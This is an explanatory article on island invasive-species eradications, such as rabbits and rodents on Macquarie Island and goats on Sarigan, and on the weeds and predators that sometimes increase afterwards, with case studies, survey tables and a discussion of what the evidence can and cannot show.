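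The first attempt at baiting began in June 2010, but low cloud and wind grounded the helicopters for three weeks at a stretch. The team gave up in late July, having baited about 8% of the island. Staff also found 960 dead animals, many from species they had not meant to kill, including scavenging birds such as skuas and giant petrels that had eaten poisoned carcasses. A federal review concluded that abandoning the project would do more harm to the island than continuing it.

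Before the second attempt, the team released another virus, this time to protect the scavengers. In February 2011 they spread rabbit haemorrhagic disease at ten sites on 200 kilograms of grated carrot, killing an estimated 80% to 90% of the island's rabbits. They timed the release early enough for the carcasses to rot or be eaten before the bait fell, but late enough that the plants would not regrow much and tempt the surviving rabbits away from the bait.

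The second baiting, in the winter of 2011, covered the whole island twice, with a third drop over the places rabbits and rats preferred. Staff searched more thoroughly than the year before and found 1,464 carcasses, or 0.11 per hectare, compared with about 0.93 per baited hectare in 2010. Springer attributes most of the decline to the rabbit virus and little to the teams who buried carcasses, since scavengers had usually reached them first. The two years differed in other ways too, but such a large decline despite more complete baiting is hard to explain without the virus.

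The disease also left far fewer rabbits to hunt. Springer calculated that if even one in a thousand of 150,000 rabbits survived, well over 100 would be left to breed. From August 2011, teams with dogs searched the island block by block and killed only 13 rabbits. The last were a litter of four found that November. Searching continued until March 2014 and covered more than 92,000 kilometres. Dogs trained to find rodents joined in 2013 and found no sign of rats or mice.

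The parks service declared success in April 2014. According to the NESP Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *Book of Hope case study*, Macquarie is the largest island in the world from which people have eradicated all three species. The work cost about A$20 million, came in under budget, and finished a year early despite the lost season. Terauds and colleagues report that the rabbit population fell from about 136,000 to effectively none in just over 12 months.

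### Recovery since the eradication

The plants began to recover before the eradication was finished. Within six months of the partial baiting in 2010, ACAP's *Hope for Macquarie Island's birds as its vegetation starts to recover* reported abundant seedlings of tussock grass and silver-leaf daisy in the baited areas. Botanists surveyed the long-term plots in the two summers from 2012 to 2014 and found that native vegetation had recovered substantially in extent and variety. The tall tussock, the cabbage and the megaherb *Pleurophyllum hookeri* all spread, and another tussock grass, *Poa litorosa*, extended beyond the few sites where it had survived. The Australian Antarctic Division's *Vegetation recovery on Macquarie Island* shows the regrowth in photographs taken at one boardwalk in 2010, 2014 and 2020. In the 2010 photograph, rabbits had eaten the daisies and tussocks almost to the ground.

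Removing the rabbits could also have helped weeds, because rabbits ate some of them. Copson and Whinam's list of the plants rabbits ate includes annual meadow grass and mouse-ear chickweed, both introduced by people. But rabbits also dug up the soil and left bare patches where weeds establish, and Bradshaw predicted in 2004 that eradication would leave fewer such places. Springer's account of the first few years describes native plants recovering and no outbreak of weeds. He adds that a shortage of money held back systematic study of the recovery, so a slow increase in weeds could have gone unnoticed.

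Removing the rats at the same time as the rabbits avoided another possible release. Bradshaw had warned that tussock would spread if the rabbits went first. Ship rats live in tussock and eat burrowing seabirds, so its spread might have led to more rats and fewer birds.

Seabirds have done well on the evidence so far. Springer reports increased breeding or breeding success among soft-plumaged, blue, grey, Cape and diving petrels. Antarctic terns moved from the rock stacks to nest on the island's cobblestone beaches. The Invasive Species Council, an Australian conservation group, says eight threatened seabird populations have rebounded. These gains can't be divided exactly between the cat eradication and the later one, because both cats and rats harmed most of these birds.

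The skua, a large predatory seabird, is the exception. Skuas on Macquarie's plateau had come to depend on rabbits. Poisoned carcasses killed many skuas, and the population had not recovered when Springer wrote. He expected it to settle at a lower number than before because the birds' main food on the plateau had gone. Skua breeding sites had also fallen by 54% on the plateau after the first virus releases, while rising by 17% along the coast. Smaller seabirds may eventually benefit, since skuas also eat them, although Bradshaw thought that hungry skuas might eat more of them at first.

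All of this depends on keeping the island free of new arrivals. Staff found mouse droppings in cargo that reached Macquarie after the baiting. In 2014, staff at the new inspection facility in Hobart caught a live mouse just before a supply ship was due to leave for the island.

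## Why do weeds spread after goats, rabbits or rats are removed?

On Macquarie Island, native tussock and herbs regrew on the bare ground after the rabbits were removed, and there were no weed outbreaks in the first few years. Elsewhere, introduced plants have filled much of the space left after goats, rabbits or sheep were removed. Which plants grow back depends on what the animals had been eating, which seeds remain in the soil or nearby, and how fast each plant grows.

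### How the ground fills up

A plant can survive heavy grazing for decades as a few bitten shoots, or only as seed. *Eradication of feral goats from small islands* describes goats eating seedlings, peeling bark and climbing trees to reach the leaves, and reports that they often prefer native plants to introduced ones. Removing goats therefore relieves native plants from grazing at least as much as it does weeds, so it isn't obvious why weeds should spread more than native plants.

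Weeds spread partly because grazing animals leave the ground bare, trampled and manured, with plenty of light and nutrients, and many weeds do best in such places. The animals may also have dispersed the weeds' seeds. On the Juan Fernández islands off Chile, rabbits, goats and cattle spread the seeds of introduced plants while overgrazing the native ones, according to Landcare Research's *Managing invasive species in a biodiversity hotspot*.

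Seeds already in the soil can germinate as soon as the seedlings have a chance of surviving, and this can help native plants too. *Eradication of feral goats from small islands* reports that botanists described the vine *Canavalia kauensis* only after a goat-proof fence allowed it to germinate and survive.

Some native plants have almost no seed left. On Round Island, off Mauritius, grazing reduced one kind of hurricane palm to a single plant. Bullock, North and colleagues tracked 15 threatened native plants on the island, and ten had not increased a decade after the last rabbit died (chapter in Veitch and Clout 2002, *Turning the tide*).

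The plants that do have seed grow at very different speeds. If a plant covers 5% of the ground it could occupy and follows the standard equation for growth towards a limit, the time it needs to reach 95% is

```
t = 2·ln(19)/r ≈ 5.9/r
```

where r is its growth rate per year. With invented rates of 2 for a weedy grass and 0.2 for a native tree, the grass needs about three years and the tree about 29. For most of the time in between, the island looks as if the weeds have won. Whether they have depends on whether tree seedlings can come up through the weeds, which the equation leaves out.

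*Evaluating the plant composition and abundance of Santa Fé, Galápagos* found that the island's vegetation was still recovering about 50 years after people removed the goats. Fast-growing shrubs had become much denser since the previous survey in 2003. The slow-growing prickly pear and *Bursera* trees had not, but their populations included more young plants.

### The vine on Sarigan

Sarigan is an island of about 500 hectares in the Northern Marianas, in the western Pacific. Feral goats and pigs were killing its forest by eating the new growth and exposing the soil to erosion. To save habitat for fruit bats and the megapode, a ground-living bird, hunters began shooting the goats and pigs from a helicopter on 1 January 1998. Within 60 days they had killed 904 goats and all 68 pigs, and they shot six more goats on later visits.

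The plants responded at once. Kessler, who worked on the project, reports in Veitch and Clout that 13 survey plots held seven plant species in 1997 and 25 in 2000. The number of herb and weed species rose from one to 11, and the number of tree species from four to nine. All the trees were native except papaya. Grassland plots that had been almost bare in 1997 were completely covered by 2000.

*Operculina ventricosa*, an invasive vine that goats readily eat, spread unexpectedly. Kessler had never seen it on Sarigan before the hunt, although a 1979 checklist recorded it there. By 2000 it covered most of the native forest in the central valley and the grassland around it.

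Kessler had no comparison site where goats remained. His plots recorded the number of species but not the area each one covered, so the evidence for the vine's spread is his own description. The end of grazing is still the most likely explanation. The hunters had also burned tall swordgrass to keep the goats from hiding in it, but the vine did poorly in swordgrass, so fire probably didn't cause the spread.

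The vine clearly spread, but it is less clear how much harm it did. Tree saplings were still growing up through it, and it shaded the soil and held moisture on badly damaged ground. Megapodes used it, and it seemed to give lizards more places to feed. Bugs had gathered to feed on it, and Kessler wondered whether they might eventually control it. His surveys ended in July 2000, two and a half years after the hunt began, so they can't show whether the vine later smothered the forest or the trees outgrew it.

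### Grasses on Round Island

Round Island gives better evidence because botanists measured the same places before and after people removed its two grazers, and because the removals were eight years apart. The 169-hectare island has the last significant remnant of an open palm forest that once grew on Mauritius. People introduced goats and rabbits in the early nineteenth century. Hunters had shot the last goats by 1978, and conservationists eradicated the rabbits in 1986.

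Bullock and colleagues estimated the percentage of ground that each kind of plant covered along fixed lines on the western and south-eastern slopes.

| Percentage of ground covered | 1975 | 1982 | 1989 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grazers present | Goats, rabbits | Rabbits | None | None |
| Non-native grasses, west | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 12.3 |
| Non-native grasses, south-east | 0.1 | 0 | 1.6 | 11.1 |
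| Native grasses, west | 3.8 | 9.3 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Native grasses, south-east | 2.5 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| All vegetation, west | 16.1 | 20.3 | 33.8 | 38.7 |
| All vegetation, south-east | 55.4 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 59.1 |

Non-native grasses stayed at or below 0.1% while rabbits were on the island, even in 1982, after the goats had gone. They spread only after the rabbits were gone too, so the rabbits had probably suppressed them. On the western slope, these grasses accounted for more than half of the increase in vegetation between 1975 and 1996. On the south-eastern slope, total cover barely changed, and the grasses spread as creepers declined from 45.5% to 28.2%.

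Bullock and colleagues had no comparison island with rabbits still on it. Their surveys were seven years apart, and a cyclone and a shooting expedition had temporarily reduced rabbit numbers before the 1975 survey. These weaknesses don't provide another explanation for the hundredfold increase on one slope, which began between 1982 and 1989.

Newly arrived weeds became able to cover more ground, but the records don't show that they were arriving any faster. Botanists found a new non-native species about every 1.4 years between 1975 and 2000, and the increase in this rate after 1986 was not statistically significant. Bullock and colleagues monitored 15 permanent plots and counted a species as important if it reached about 10% cover in at least one of them. Non-native species made up 43% of the important species in 1975 and 75% in 1996. *Achyranthes aspera*, a tall herb first found on the island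 in 1992, was growing in 13 of the 15 plots four years later.

Some weeds declined after the rabbits were gone. Tobacco grew in seven of the plots in 1982 and in none by 1989. Rabbits avoid eating tobacco, so it had thrived where they ate the plants competing with it, and it lost that advantage without them. Tomato plants appeared in the plots after the eradication and then declined. Grasses were still increasing on the south-eastern slope in 1996, so their increase had lasted at least ten years.

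The palms also recovered over the same period. The most common species, *Latania loddigesii*, had its first major crop of young trees in at least a century. Its oldest trees had declined by 62% since 1975, and Bullock and colleagues estimated that the species would probably have disappeared from the island by 2010 without the eradications. The total weight of reptiles per hectare rose roughly tenfold, mostly because of one native skink.

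The survey raised concerns about the next generation of trees. In the permanent plots, *Latania* seedlings fell from 8.2 per square metre in 1975 to 1.6 in 1996. The plots lay where the trees were densest, so crowding may have thinned the seedlings, but there was also less open ground for seeds to land on and more competition from other plants. The survey couldn't separate these explanations. If competition from weeds is the main cause, their spread could eventually undo part of the recovery.

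### Fennel and annual grasses on Santa Cruz Island

Santa Cruz, the largest of California's Channel Islands, had about 20,000 feral sheep by the 1980s. The Nature Conservancy, a charity that managed the western 90% of the island, had more than 36,000 sheep shot there between 1981 and 1988. It also removed almost all the cattle in 1988.

Fennel, a tall Mediterranean herb, then spread rapidly. Klinger, Schuyler and Sterner, writing in Veitch and Clout, call the removal of the cattle and sheep a likely trigger. The cattle were removed in the same year the sheep campaign ended, so the timing can't show which animal had been holding the fennel back.

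Their own measurements are of the grassland as a whole, from plants recorded in 21 plots during seven springs between 1984 and 1993. Native herbs and grasses made up about 59% of the species but only 30% of the records, because introduced plants were much more common. Total plant cover was 37% greater in 1991–93 than in 1984–89, and the introduced annual grasses increased most where sheep had grazed hardest.

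The weather makes this hard to interpret. All but one of the years from 1984 to 1991 were dry, and more rain fell from 1992, so the plants might have thickened even with sheep present. Klinger and colleagues had no plots where sheep stayed throughout, but they could compare heavily and lightly grazed ground. Introduced grasses were more frequent on the lightly grazed ground until 1989 and on the heavily grazed ground from 1991. Rain fell on both, so the reversal points to release from grazing. But the team surveyed only ten plots in 1989 and 11 in 1991.

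The introduced grasses displaced native herbs mostly by growing more densely where they were already present, and invasion by new species contributed little. Dead grass also built up as litter, and native grasses became less frequent as litter increased. By changing the ground in this way, weeds could persist long after their first flush of growth. The plot data end in 1993, five years after the eradication, but *Dudleya nesiotica*, a rare succulent that grows nowhere else, declined from 30.6 stems per square metre that year to 3.6 in 1998 as introduced plants and litter spread through its habitat.

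Another rare herb, *Thysanocarpus conchuliferus*, survived at 11 of its 14 known sites in 1991 but at only one of them seven years later. Introduced grass had changed all the sites, and feral pigs had dug up five.

Woody plants did much better. Of 43 plant species found only on the California islands, 33 occurred in more one-kilometre squares in 1995–96 than in 1991–92. Klinger and colleagues list 23 species as responding positively, 20 of them shrubs or trees. They suggest that woody plants suffer less from competition with the weeds, which are mostly low and soft-stemmed. Systematic searches began only in 1991, three years after the eradication, so the comparison misses any earlier changes.

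### Seedlings and mosquitoes on Palmyra

Rats affect plants differently from goats because rats eat seeds and seedlings and leave mature trees standing. Removing rats changes which trees will replace the present forest, and the effect can take decades to show in the canopy.

Island Conservation, The Nature Conservancy and the US Fish and Wildlife Service removed ship rats from Palmyra Atoll, in the central Pacific, in 2011. Wolf, Young and colleagues (2018), in *Invasive rat eradication strongly impacts plant recruitment on a tropical atoll*, compared tree and palm seedling numbers before and after. Seedlings increased for five of the six native tree species studied. The researchers had found no seedlings of *Pisonia grandis*, one of the atoll's dominant trees, before the eradication. Wolf told UC Santa Barbara that seedlings carpeted the forest floor afterwards.

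Coconut palms, which are not native to the atoll, also produced more seedlings once the rats were gone. Mongabay's *Plant communities roar back after rat removal from Pacific islands* (2018) reports that the researchers thought managers might have to do more to restore the forest fully. If coconuts fill the gaps as old trees fall, the canopy could end up with fewer native trees even though they are reproducing again.

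The headline of Island Conservation's *Study Shows 5000% Increase in Native Trees on Rat-free Palmyra Atoll* overstates what the study measured. The researchers counted seedlings, most of which will die before they become trees, and a percentage increase can be enormous when the starting number is close to zero. The study also lacked a comparison atoll that still had rats. A single good seed year is a poor explanation for gains in five species at once, including one whose seedlings nobody had found before, though it could explain a burst of one species. Five years of monitoring was too short to tell which seedlings will reach the canopy.

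Removing one invasive species can also eliminate another, as probably happened on Palmyra. The Asian tiger mosquito, an introduced species that carries disease, disappeared after the rats did, according to Island Conservation's *Research and Discoveries in Island Restoration in 2018*. The mosquito had probably depended on the rats for blood. Other introduced mosquitoes survived, so the loss of rats didn't make the atoll uninhabitable for all mosquitoes. Palmyra is a single atoll with no comparison site, and the group reporting the result helped to remove the rats, but the mosquito's disappearance is good evidence that it lost something it needed.

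Something similar may have happened on Sarigan. A dung-breeding fly had been so common there that people had to cover their food, but on the last visit, after the goats and pigs had gone, Kessler saw fewer than five. He collected no insect data and describes the evidence as anecdotal.

### When the plant people remove is itself a weed

Secondary invasion, in which clearing one weed lets others spread, can happen without a grazer. A dominant weed takes light, water and nutrients that other introduced plants could use, so killing it lets them grow more. New weeds may also arrive from outside the cleared area.

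Removing one invasive species could release another in most of the places that managers look after. *Managing multi-species plant invasions when interactions influence their impact* (Brandt, Png and colleagues, 2023) cites surveys in which more than two-thirds of areas managed for conservation contained more than one invasive plant. In a study of 13 countries, more than half of the grassland plots did too.

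Pearson and colleagues reviewed secondary invasion in 2016. As Brandt and colleagues report their findings, the plants that surge are often ones already listed as noxious or invasive in the region, so the replacement is not usually harmless. Brandt and colleagues also give figures from three other sources:

| Evidence | Share reporting an increase in invaders after control |
|---|---|
| Selected studies from around the world (2011) | About 25% |
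| Selected studies of weed control in US national parks (2014) | 44% |
| Land managers surveyed in Australia (2009) | 52% |

These figures measure different things. The first two count published studies, in which researchers may not have looked for other weeds. The third depends on what managers noticed and remember. Together they suggest that secondary invasion isn't rare, but they don't give the chance that a particular weeding project will fail.

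The effect can be large. In a Montana experiment, Ortega and Pearson sprayed plots of spotted knapweed, an introduced herb, with a herbicide that kills broad-leaved plants, and compared them with unsprayed plots. Knapweed cover fell by 70% to 80%, but cheatgrass, an introduced annual grass, increased about tenfold. Six years later knapweed was still more than 60% lower in the sprayed plots, but the grassland wasn't necessarily healthier, because cheatgrass makes wildfires more frequent. Like the selective rat poison in the competition model, the herbicide had the drawback of killing only one of two competitors.

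Brandt and colleagues treat a weed's total effect as its abundance multiplied by the effect of each plant. If two weeds don't interact, removing one subtracts its share of the damage. If they compete, the survivor becomes more abundant, and the damage can stay the same or grow. If one helps the other, removing the helper should reduce both, but its effects on the site may persist after it is gone. In New Zealand, lodgepole pines changed how nutrients cycle through the soil, and the change persisted after people removed the trees. Introduced grasses and herbs then invaded the cleared ground.

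Clearing a weed doesn't always end this way. Hughes, Uowolo and Togia (2012), in *Recovery of native forest after removal of an invasive tree*, found that native forest in American Samoa recovered after the removal of *Falcataria moluccana*, an invasive tree that adds nitrogen to the soil. Island Conservation (2026) describes a review of 151 studies that found recovery was more likely where people had disturbed the land little and few other invasive species remained. That fits the cases above, since whichever plants are close enough to use a cleared patch take it over.

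### Choosing the season

If removing an invasive species helps other weeds by leaving them more light, water and nutrients, the effect should depend on whether those weeds are growing at the time. Torres and colleagues tested this in 2023 on Isla Victoria, in Argentine Patagonia, where two introduced shrubs, sweetbriar rose and Scotch broom, dominate parts of the forest. Bernard-Verdier describes the experiment in *Tackling unintended consequences of invasive species removal*.

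The researchers removed either the rose or the broom, in early summer or late autumn, and examined 60 plots a year later. They also ran a version of the experiment in containers under controlled conditions. Removal in late autumn led to less secondary invasion than removal in early summer. In autumn the soil was wetter and plants were growing slowly, so removal caused little or no sudden increase in available resources. In early summer the neighbouring plants were in full growth and could use the resources that removal freed.

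The result also depended on which shrub was removed. When the rose was removed, the broom spread, probably because the rose had been taking soil water the broom needed. The extra broom then seems to have limited the native plants. Removing the broom didn't benefit the rose, but it did benefit less common introduced plants, probably by releasing nitrogen. On this evidence, removing the rose alone is riskier than removing the broom alone.

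The results cover one year on one island. Late removal might only delay the competitors until spring, and a one-year survey can't rule out that the two treatments end up alike after several seasons. Still, changing the date is easy for a manager, so the idea is worth testing wherever winter stops plant growth.

### Weeding, planting and keeping some grazers

The obvious way to stop a weed from spreading is to kill it while the grazers still limit it to a few plants, but those plants are hard to find. Kessler had not seen the vine on Sarigan and could have learned of it only from an old plant list. Searching such lists before shooting begins would be cheap, as would fencing a small plot to see what grows when goats can't reach it.

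On Round Island, staff weeded early in the invasion. Bullock and colleagues report that this had kept *Desmanthus virgatus*, the only non-native woody shrub to establish itself there, under control. They thought the shrub's future would matter a good deal to the island's vegetation. Rules introduced in 1986 to stop people bringing in seeds had less visible effect. New species kept appearing at about the same rate, but visitor numbers were generally rising, so the rules may have prevented new species from appearing even faster.

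Removing competing weeds together can also work. A 2020 study cited by Brandt and colleagues found that removing two introduced grasses at once from the Brazilian savanna increased the variety and weight of native plants more than removing either alone. However, the study was not done where a grazer had just been removed.

Planting natives makes sense because weeds have more difficulty taking over ground that natives already cover. Brandt and colleagues advise considering planting even when the weeds don't interact with each other, because clearing any of them leaves space. Conservationists have planted native Mauritian trees on Round Island since 1986, but Bullock and colleagues chose to study how plants recovered without help, so their surveys don't measure the effect of the planting. Klinger and colleagues thought that *Thysanocarpus* on Santa Cruz would probably need to be grown off the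 island to survive.

Some managers might prefer to keep a few grazers. Round Island was accidentally in a similar situation from 1978 to 1986, when it had rabbits but no goats. Non-native grasses stayed almost absent, but recovery was limited, and young palms did not establish in large numbers until the rabbits were gone too. Similarly, native herbs on Santa Cruz were relatively more common on open, heavily grazed slopes than under thick introduced grass, but the sheep that kept those slopes open also destroyed shrubs and exposed soil to erosion.

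Replacing the goats and rabbits with a different grazer might help native plants. Early reports suggest that giant tortoises lived on Round Island before the goats and rabbits, and some of its native plants do best on open ground. Two of them, the grass *Vetiveria arguta* and the herb *Phyllanthus mauritianus*, declined after the rabbits were removed. An animal that cropped the introduced grasses without eating palm seedlings to the ground might keep ground open for both plants, but the eradications did not test this.

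## Which invasive animals have increased after another was removed?

Increases are harder to prove in animals than in plants. Botanists can measure how much ground a weed covers in the same plot each year, but rats, mice and feral cats hide and move mostly at night, so ecologists often judge their numbers from trap catches or from what happens to the birds they eat. In some well-known cases, there is little evidence except that the increase followed the removal.

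### Petrels on Little Barrier Island

Little Barrier Island, or Te Hauturu-o-Toi, is a 3,083-hectare reserve off northern New Zealand. Almost all the world's Cook's petrels breed there, about 50,000 pairs according to the NZ Herald. These pigeon-sized seabirds nest in burrows and lay a single egg. Pacific rats probably reached the island with early Māori settlers, and cats arrived in about 1867. Conservation staff killed all the cats between 1977 and 1980, mainly with traps and poison. In 2004 the Department of Conservation eradicated the rats by dropping 55 tonnes of bait from helicopters.

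The 24 years between the two operations gave ecologists three periods to compare. Rayner, Hauber and colleagues (2007), in *Spatial heterogeneity of mesopredator release within an oceanic island system*, combined burrow records going back to the early 1970s with their own from 2004 to 2007. They modelled the share of burrows that produced a chick at high and low altitude. The high-altitude results were:

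| Predators on the island | Burrows that produced a chick |
|---|---|
| Cats and rats | 28% |
| Rats only | 11% |
| Neither | 60% |

At the low site, neither removal changed breeding success significantly.

There is very good evidence that rats were killing the petrel chicks. *Costs and benefits for biodiversity following rat and cat eradication* (Griffiths, Bell and colleagues, 2019) reports that breeding success in the high forest, where 90% of the petrels nest, averaged 5% before the rats were eradicated and about 60% in the next season. Bird rescue centres on the mainland received ten times as many newly fledged chicks that season.

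The evidence that removing the cats released the rats is weaker. Ecologists trapped Pacific rats along fixed lines from 1977 to 1984 and found that numbers fluctuated widely, with no significant difference attributable to the loss of the cats. Staff were already killing cats when the trapping began, so it is a poor guide to earlier rat numbers. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rats might have increased only on the high slopes, though they call the whole explanation a hypothesis. Rats might also have entered burrows more freely once the cats were gone, which trap lines would not detect.

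Breeding success did not change at the low site, which points to a cause on the high slopes. A change at sea, such as less food for the parents, should have affected birds nesting at all altitudes. Griffiths and colleagues also report an unexplained fall in skinks after the cats had gone and before the rats were removed. A rise in rats would explain it, although the evidence for the fall is partly anecdotal.

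Live Science's *Birds Glad Cats Eat Rats* quotes the researchers calling it "puzzling" that rats did so little harm on the lower slopes. They suggested that rats there had a wider range of other food. In the 1999 cat, rat and bird model, more of this other food makes each rat less dangerous to birds but also lets the island support more rats, so it wouldn't necessarily reduce the total harm. Testing the researchers' suggestion would require measuring what rats ate at each altitude.

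Breeding success also leaves out the adults. Cats can kill adult petrels at their burrows, and the loss of an adult matters a great deal in a species that can live for 30 years. If each pair nests every year, s is the share of nests that produce a chick and j is the share of chicks that live to breed, then the yearly growth rate of the adult population is roughly

```
½·s·j − adult death rate
```

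If half of the chicks live to breed (an invented figure), the first term falls from 7% to just under 3% when s falls from 0.28 to 0.11. On that assumption, removing the cats would still have helped the petrels if cats had been killing more than about 4% of the adults each year. The NZ Herald reports that the petrels continued to decline after 1980, so any gain in adult survival was probably not enough to stop the decline. But a drop in chick production alone can't show that the birds would have been better off with the cats. *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control* similarly adds up the harm from both predators for tropicbirds on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean.

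### An experiment with four mammals

We can't know what would have happened on Little Barrier Island if the cats had stayed. A field experiment in New Zealand forests came much closer to a fair test. In *Unexpected consequences of control*, Ruscoe, Ramsey and colleagues (2011) studied four introduced mammals that live together: the brushtail possum, a tree-living marsupial from Australia that eats mostly plants; the ship rat; the house mouse; and the stoat, a small relative of the weasel that hunts both rodents.

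They used a replicated before-after control-impact design. Researchers count the animals at several sites, remove a species from some of them, leave the others alone, and count again. The effect of the removal is

```
(change at treated sites) − (change at untreated sites)
```

Suppose an index of rat numbers rises from 10 to 30 where people removed possums. If it also rises from 10 to 22 where they did not, because the trees produced a lot of seed that year, the removal accounts for 8 points of the 20-point rise. Someone who compared only the numbers before and after removal would attribute all 20 to it. Using several sites of each kind makes one unusual valley less likely to determine the result.

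| Species the researchers reduced | What happened to the others |
|---|---|
| Stoats | No measurable change in rats or mice |
| Possums | Rats increased |
| Rats | Mice increased |

Ruscoe and colleagues concluded that competition mattered more than predation in this group. Possums and rats both eat fruit and seeds, so fewer possums left more food for rats. The increase in mice is harder to classify. Rats both eat mice and compete with them, so the experiment can show that rats limit mouse numbers but not whether they do so through predation or competition.

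The lack of any response to stoat removal is consistent with *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand*, a review of eleven introduced species. It concludes that food and breeding seasons determine the numbers of small mammals, and that predators follow their prey. Stoats and cats did not prevent rats, mice or rabbits from multiplying when they first arrived. Finding no response in the field is still weaker evidence than finding one, because stoats travel far and new ones can soon replace those that trappers kill.

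This doesn't contradict the Little Barrier Island result. Food may already limit the ship rats in these forests, in which case removing stoats would change little. The island's cats hunted a different species of rat and might have had more effect.

The possum result matters to managers because New Zealand has poisoned possums over large areas, mainly to stop them spreading tuberculosis to cattle. The poison also kills many rats, but rats breed much faster than possums and recover first. They then face less competition from possums for fruit, and they are more dangerous than possums to small nesting birds.

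Mice also increased in a fenced sanctuary of 500 hectares at Tawharanui, in northern New Zealand. *Responses of house mice to the removal of mammalian predators and competitors* compares mice trapped in 2007 with those trapped in 2001, before managers began removing the other mammals. Densities were significantly higher in 2007 in three of the four habitats, including forest where the earlier trapping had caught none. Mouse numbers can vary greatly between years, so a comparison of two years in one place would be weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the experiment.

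### Mice that attack albatrosses

On a few islands, mice now eat albatrosses alive, gnawing wounds in their heads and backs while the birds stay on their nests. Seabird biologists had long thought mice, the smallest of these invaders, were fairly harmless to seabirds. People often describe the attacks as surprise effects because a larger invader had earlier been removed from two of the islands, Marion and Midway.

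In the nineteenth century, sealers brought mice to Marion Island, now part of South Africa, in the southern Indian Ocean. In 1949 people introduced five cats to control the mice, and by the 1970s more than 2,000 cats were killing an estimated 450,000 seabirds a year. From 1977 conservation staff used a feline virus, night shooting and traps against the cats, and removed the last one in 1991. Biologists first recorded mice attacking wandering albatross chicks there in 2003.

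Press accounts disagree on what happened in between. Correio Braziliense's *Cinco gatos levados a uma ilha para combater ratos causaram desastre ambiental* (2026) says that rodents increased because no predator was left to control them. La República's *Ratones atacan a aves en Sudáfrica* (2026) blames a warmer climate and a winter shortage of the invertebrates that mice used to eat. Scientists have mostly studied the climate explanation. McClelland (2013), in *Ecology of the Black-faced Sheathbill on Marion Island*, found that the yearly peak in mouse numbers had more than doubled in a decade, and attributed the increase to a longer breeding season in a milder climate. McClelland, Altwegg and colleagues (2018), in *Climate change leads to increasing population density*, returned to the question with three decades of data.

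The timing also favours climate as the explanation for that doubling. Suppose that the cats had been holding the mice at half the number the island could feed. Under the standard equation for growth towards a limit, the time the mice need to go from half to 95% of that number is

```
t = ln(19)/r ≈ 2.9/r
```

This takes about one year at a growth rate of 3 a year, and three years at a rate of 1. A release that began as the last cats died should have ended by the mid-1990s, so it can't easily explain why the population was still doubling in the following decade, unless the food supply or the climate was also changing. Ecologists had written by 1990 that the mice seemed to be increasing, possibly because of warmer temperatures, although cats were already scarce by then.

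Removing the cats may still have contributed to the increase in mice on Marion. *Ego network analysis of the trophic structure of an island land bird*, a study of the sheathbill's place in Marion's food web, reports that mice increased after 1991 and that longer, warmer seasons helped them. This is compatible with both cat removal and warming as causes. No similar island kept its cats while the climate warmed, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

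Gough Island, in the South Atlantic, is a partial comparison. Mice are its only introduced mammal, and it never had cats. In the early 2000s, researchers identified mice as the most probable cause of heavy losses among its seabird chicks. Mice can therefore start killing seabirds even where no cats have been removed. As mice multiply, they may run short of other food and turn to seabirds, since McClelland found that they had reduced invertebrates on Marion by up to a hundredfold in some habitats. Wandering albatross chicks sit on their nests through the winter, when that shortage is worst.

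On Midway Atoll, in the North Pacific, ship rats competed with mice. The rats arrived during the Second World War, and wildlife staff had eradicated them by the late 1990s, but the mice survived. Given the forest experiment, it is reasonable to expect that the mice increased once the rats were gone. However, people first noticed mice attacking adult Laysan albatrosses on Sand Island, the atoll's largest island, in the winter of 2015. A mouse population freed from rats would have reached its full size within a few years, so the removal can't by itself explain why the attacks started nearly two decades later. The attacks may have required the removal of the rats but been set off by a dry season, a change in food or a habit that spread among the mice.

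Hunger is not a well-supported explanation either. *An invasive appetite* identifies what 318 mice trapped on Sand Island in 2018 and 2019 had eaten, using DNA from droppings and chemical traces in hair. The mice ate mainly insects and other arthropods, and much less albatross. Their diet changed little over the year, which suggests that they were not necessarily short of food. Most of the plants and arthropods they ate were introduced species, so eradicating the mice could allow some of those species to increase.

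Attempts to remove the mice have gone poorly so far. *Population dynamics and resource availability drive seasonal shifts*, a study of mice on the Farallon Islands off California, notes that mouse eradications have historically failed more often than rat eradications, though successes are now common. On Gough, a helicopter campaign in 2021 killed almost all the mice, but a camera filmed a survivor that December. On Midway, staff spread bait in 2023 and found live mice later that year.

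The mouse eradication on Marion Island has not begun. According to Correio Braziliense, a trial on about 975 hectares is planned for April to May 2027, and the total cost is about US$25 million. La República reports that the drop over the whole island should follow in the southern winter of 2028. Bizcommunity's *Swiss foundation pledges $10m to the Mouse-Free Marion Project* reports that the project had secured about 60% of its funding target. The planners are drawing on experience elsewhere. Cooper (2026), in *The Mouse-Free Marion Project continued to spread the word during 2026*, shows them at a New Zealand workshop on the difficulties of mouse eradication with Keith Springer, who worked on the eradication on Macquarie Island.

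### Foxes and cats in Australia

Australia has the same problem over areas too large for eradication. Land managers lay meat baits containing the poison 1080 to protect native mammals from red foxes. Feral cats prefer live prey and take few of these baits, so baiting, like the selective rat poison in the competition model, mainly kills one of two competitors. Foxes compete with cats for rabbits and small mammals and sometimes kill cats, so managers have worried for decades that killing foxes might increase cat numbers.

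The best-known evidence for a release comes from Heirisson Prong, a peninsula in Western Australia. In a study published in 2000, Risbey and colleagues compared three neighbouring areas: one with control of both foxes and cats, one with control of foxes only, and one with no control of either. Where only foxes were controlled, cats became about three times as abundant and catches of small mammals fell by about 80%. The experiment had only one area of each kind, so local differences could have affected the result.

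In the south-west of the state, the woylie, a small relative of the kangaroo, recovered after fox baiting began but then declined again. Marlow and colleagues found in 2015 that cats were more abundant after sustained fox control and had become the woylie's main predator. This is a serious conservation problem even if there were fewer predators in total, because cats can hunt woylies in places where foxes once did most of the killing.

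Studies differ on whether cats increase after foxes are removed. Molsher and colleagues removed foxes from part of a site in New South Wales and reported in 2017 that cat numbers changed little. However, the cats ate more carrion and invertebrates, kept to smaller home ranges and hunted more in open country. In Victoria, Rees and colleagues found in 2023 that fox control can increase cat density and change how cats behave.

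The change in behaviour could explain part of the disagreement. If cats come into the open once foxes are scarce, people who count them by spotlight or from tracks on roads will find more of them, even if their number hasn't changed. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by identifying individual cats from their coat markings in camera photographs, because repeated photographs let them estimate how many cats they missed. The result in Victoria came from cameras, which suggests that the concern about increasing cat numbers is not just due to how cats were counted.

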